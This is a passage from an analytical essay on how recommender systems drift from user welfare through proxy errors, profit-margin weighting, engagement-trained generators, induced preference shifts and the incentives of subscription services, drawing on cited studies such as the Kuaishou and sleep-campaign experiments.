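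El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when errors are heavy-tailed, score and welfare can be negatively correlated among the top items, so choosing a still higher score can make the user worse off. Under their rule of thumb for such errors, a proxy with a 0.9 correlation to the goal is safe only for picking out roughly the better half of the items. Picking out the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows a few dozen posts out of thousands is about that selective.

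Nobody has shown which kind of error real recommenders make. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot answers and found mostly light tails. They also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that the relationship between error and quality matters as well as the tail. A score such as X's, built mainly from predicted probabilities with fixed weights, can't produce unlimited errors, but its weights differ so much that one mistake can still decide the order of posts. Overestimating by ten percentage points the chance that someone will copy a post's link adds 2 to the score, four times as much as a like that is certain to happen.

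Generated content makes independence even less plausible, because a generator trained on the score can learn which features produce errors.

Margin can enter the same calculation as a third quantity. Let it also follow the standard normal distribution, independently of the other two, and give it the weight w from the formula at the start. With 1,000 items and normal errors, the winner's average welfare and margin are:

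| Weight on margin | Winner's welfare | Winner's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

Raising the weight on margin from 0 to 0.5 lowers the user's welfare by 6% and gives the platform more than half of the margin it would get at full weight. Light steering is therefore profitable and hard to notice. If the recommender made no errors but gave margin a weight of 1, the winning item's welfare would be 2.29, the same as if it used the faulty proxy and gave margin no weight.

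### Generators that learn from clicks

Some advertising systems already use engagement to generate or adjust content. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train the model behind it. Meta collected pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained a second model to predict which would get the higher click rate. It then trained the text model to write versions that the second model scored highly.

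In a ten-week test with almost 35,000 advertisers, those with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model only imitated good advertisements. The training included a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't guarantee a good result if the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed. Advertisers also chose which versions to run, so they could reject bad ones.

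Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, go further by connecting a recommender directly to a video generator. They work mainly at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and tested the system on a platform with over 400 million daily users. An ordinary recommender predicts which existing video a person will like. Their system predicts a set of codes for the topic and style of a video the person would like, whether or not such a video exists. A language model turns the codes into a shot-by-shot script, and AI agents plan the pictures, sound and effects. The system stores finished videos by code, so people with similar predicted tastes can share one, which lowers the cost per viewing.

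User feedback is the main training objective, and video quality and a match with the person's interests are constraints. In live tests with advertisements, the system increased advertising revenue by up to 1.87% over a strong existing recommender.

Neither result shows whether viewers benefited, because people may click more often when an advertisement explains a useful product better or when it is harder to resist. But the second system shows that a platform can generate video to match a viewer's predicted tastes without the viewer requesting it, at least when an advertiser is paying. An entertainment feed could use the same method, since the product information is an optional input.

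### Recommendations that outlast their cause

The discussion so far has assumed that the user's tastes are fixed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when recommendations change them. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement can therefore increase it by moving people towards those tastes, even if no engineer intended this.

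In simulations, such a system drove users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. To judge whether a shift is a problem, Carroll and colleagues compared it with how tastes would have developed under random recommendations. They then trained a recommender that avoided large departures from this baseline while still engaging users. This approach is cautious because it also penalises welcome changes, such as when a recommender helps someone discover jazz. The users were simulated, so the study shows that the incentive exists but not how strongly real platforms respond to it.

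In the X experiment, real users who were moved to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activist accounts. Gauthier and colleagues argue that people keep following these accounts after the algorithm is off, which helps explain why turning it off didn't reverse its political effects.

The recommender can change too. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a week-long campaign in 2022 on a large Chinese short-video platform, for which celebrities recorded video messages telling people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a constant to the scores of these videos for a random 10% of users, and removed the boost for each user after showing them one of the videos. Each user therefore saw at most one boosted video, while the average user sees about 400 videos a day.

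The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the boost ended, night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. During those eight weeks, the share of recommended videos about games was almost 4% larger than in the control group, while the shares for books and music were 2.4% and 1% smaller.

Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content. It couldn't learn this because people can't respond to videos they never see. The boost produced new data, and the recommender adjusted its later choices, including those for related topics. People also watched a larger share of what it showed them, which suggests a better match. But a better match at three in the morning isn't necessarily good for someone who needs to sleep, and viewing data can't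 show whether it is. The effect is also surprisingly large, since it implies that people who saw a reminder because of the boost used the app almost twice as much at night that week.

The first-party track in the opening example could stay on top after its boost ended. The sleep campaign suggests that a boost can also help related items. Suppose a music service boosts its own ambient tracks for a week and some listeners like them. The recommender then plays more ambient music in general, a genre in which the service owns many tracks. An auditor would need a record of past boosts and a comparison group that never received them to detect this afterwards.

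The same mechanism limits a boost's effect, because the recommender learns to play fewer of the promoted tracks if listeners skip them. A boost works best for content people would have liked anyway, so some of its lasting effect may be a real improvement. The important question, as with boosts for new releases, is whether outside musicians get the same trial.

### Would another objective keep margin out?

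Researchers have proposed several replacements for engagement. They all change how a platform estimates value to the user, but none by itself stops the platform from adding a term for margin afterwards.

One proposal is to train a model on survey answers to predict whether a person would say they want more of an item. Platforms get far fewer of these answers than clicks, and the Twitter audit shows that stated wishes can favour attacks on political opponents. Still, this is the most useful proposal for detecting steering, because it gives an estimate of value that doesn't depend on cost. An auditor with access to the estimates could check whether first-party items rank higher than their predicted answers justify.

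Optimising for long-term retention is the weakest protection. Retention matters to a platform because it brings in money, so a manager can readily accept a small loss of subscribers for a larger saving on royalties. Optimising for retention also creates the incentive to change users' tastes that Carroll and his co-authors describe. A listener who loves background music would be easy to keep and cheap to serve for a platform that can generate endless amounts of it.

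Letting users state their goals gives them more control over the kind of content they see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked X feeds by chosen values and tested whether 141 people could tell such a feed from the ordinary one. OpenAI let Sora's users describe their mood in plain words. But hundreds of tracks fit a request for calm piano music, and the service can still choose the cheapest. Spotify's Perfect Fit Content was made for this kind of demand.

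A bridging criterion doesn't depend on who owns an item, and a platform can't meet it by pleasing only one political side. But it was designed to reduce division, so it is little help to a listener choosing between two lullabies. A generator could also learn to make bland content that everyone accepts.

To keep margin out of its recommendations, a platform would need a separate rule that withholds data on cost and ownership from the ranking model. The rule would also have to cover the reward used to train any generator, temporary boosts, and the staff who decide which version of the recommender to launch. If those staff could see the data, they could test ten versions that ignore margin and release the most profitable one.

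To test whether the rule works, the platform could keep a random group of users on a ranking that an outsider had verified, and ask both this group and its other users to rate what they saw without knowing who supplied it. Netflix has kept some subscribers on an old recommender for several months to measure the effect of its improvements, so the method is practical, but the platform has to agree to it.

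### Does a subscription align the platform with its users?

Many models rule out this conflict by assumption. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025), for example, assumes that a platform maximises its users' total welfare, and says that this aligns closely with the platform's revenue. The assumption is most plausible for subscription services, because people who get good recommendations stay and will pay more, and the service earns no extra fee when someone watches for another hour.

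In the crisps example, a platform funded by advertising earns about twice as much from ten items as from five, even if the user gains nothing from the visit. A subscription service earns the same either way, and if it owes a royalty on each play, it has a reason to prefer the shorter session.

Subscribers leave only when the service is no longer worth its price. Someone who values it at 5 more than the fee and someone who values it at 1 more both stay, so the service can let recommendations get worse for the first person without losing a payment. The subscribers it does lose are those who were already close to leaving, and their tastes may differ from everyone else's. If the service measures satisfaction by hours of use, it can also mistake compulsive use for satisfaction.

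Under a flat fee, recommending cheaper content is also one of the few ways a platform can earn more from an existing subscriber. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to keep people watching too long, but where royalties depend on what people play, the platform still has a strong incentive to recommend cheaper content.
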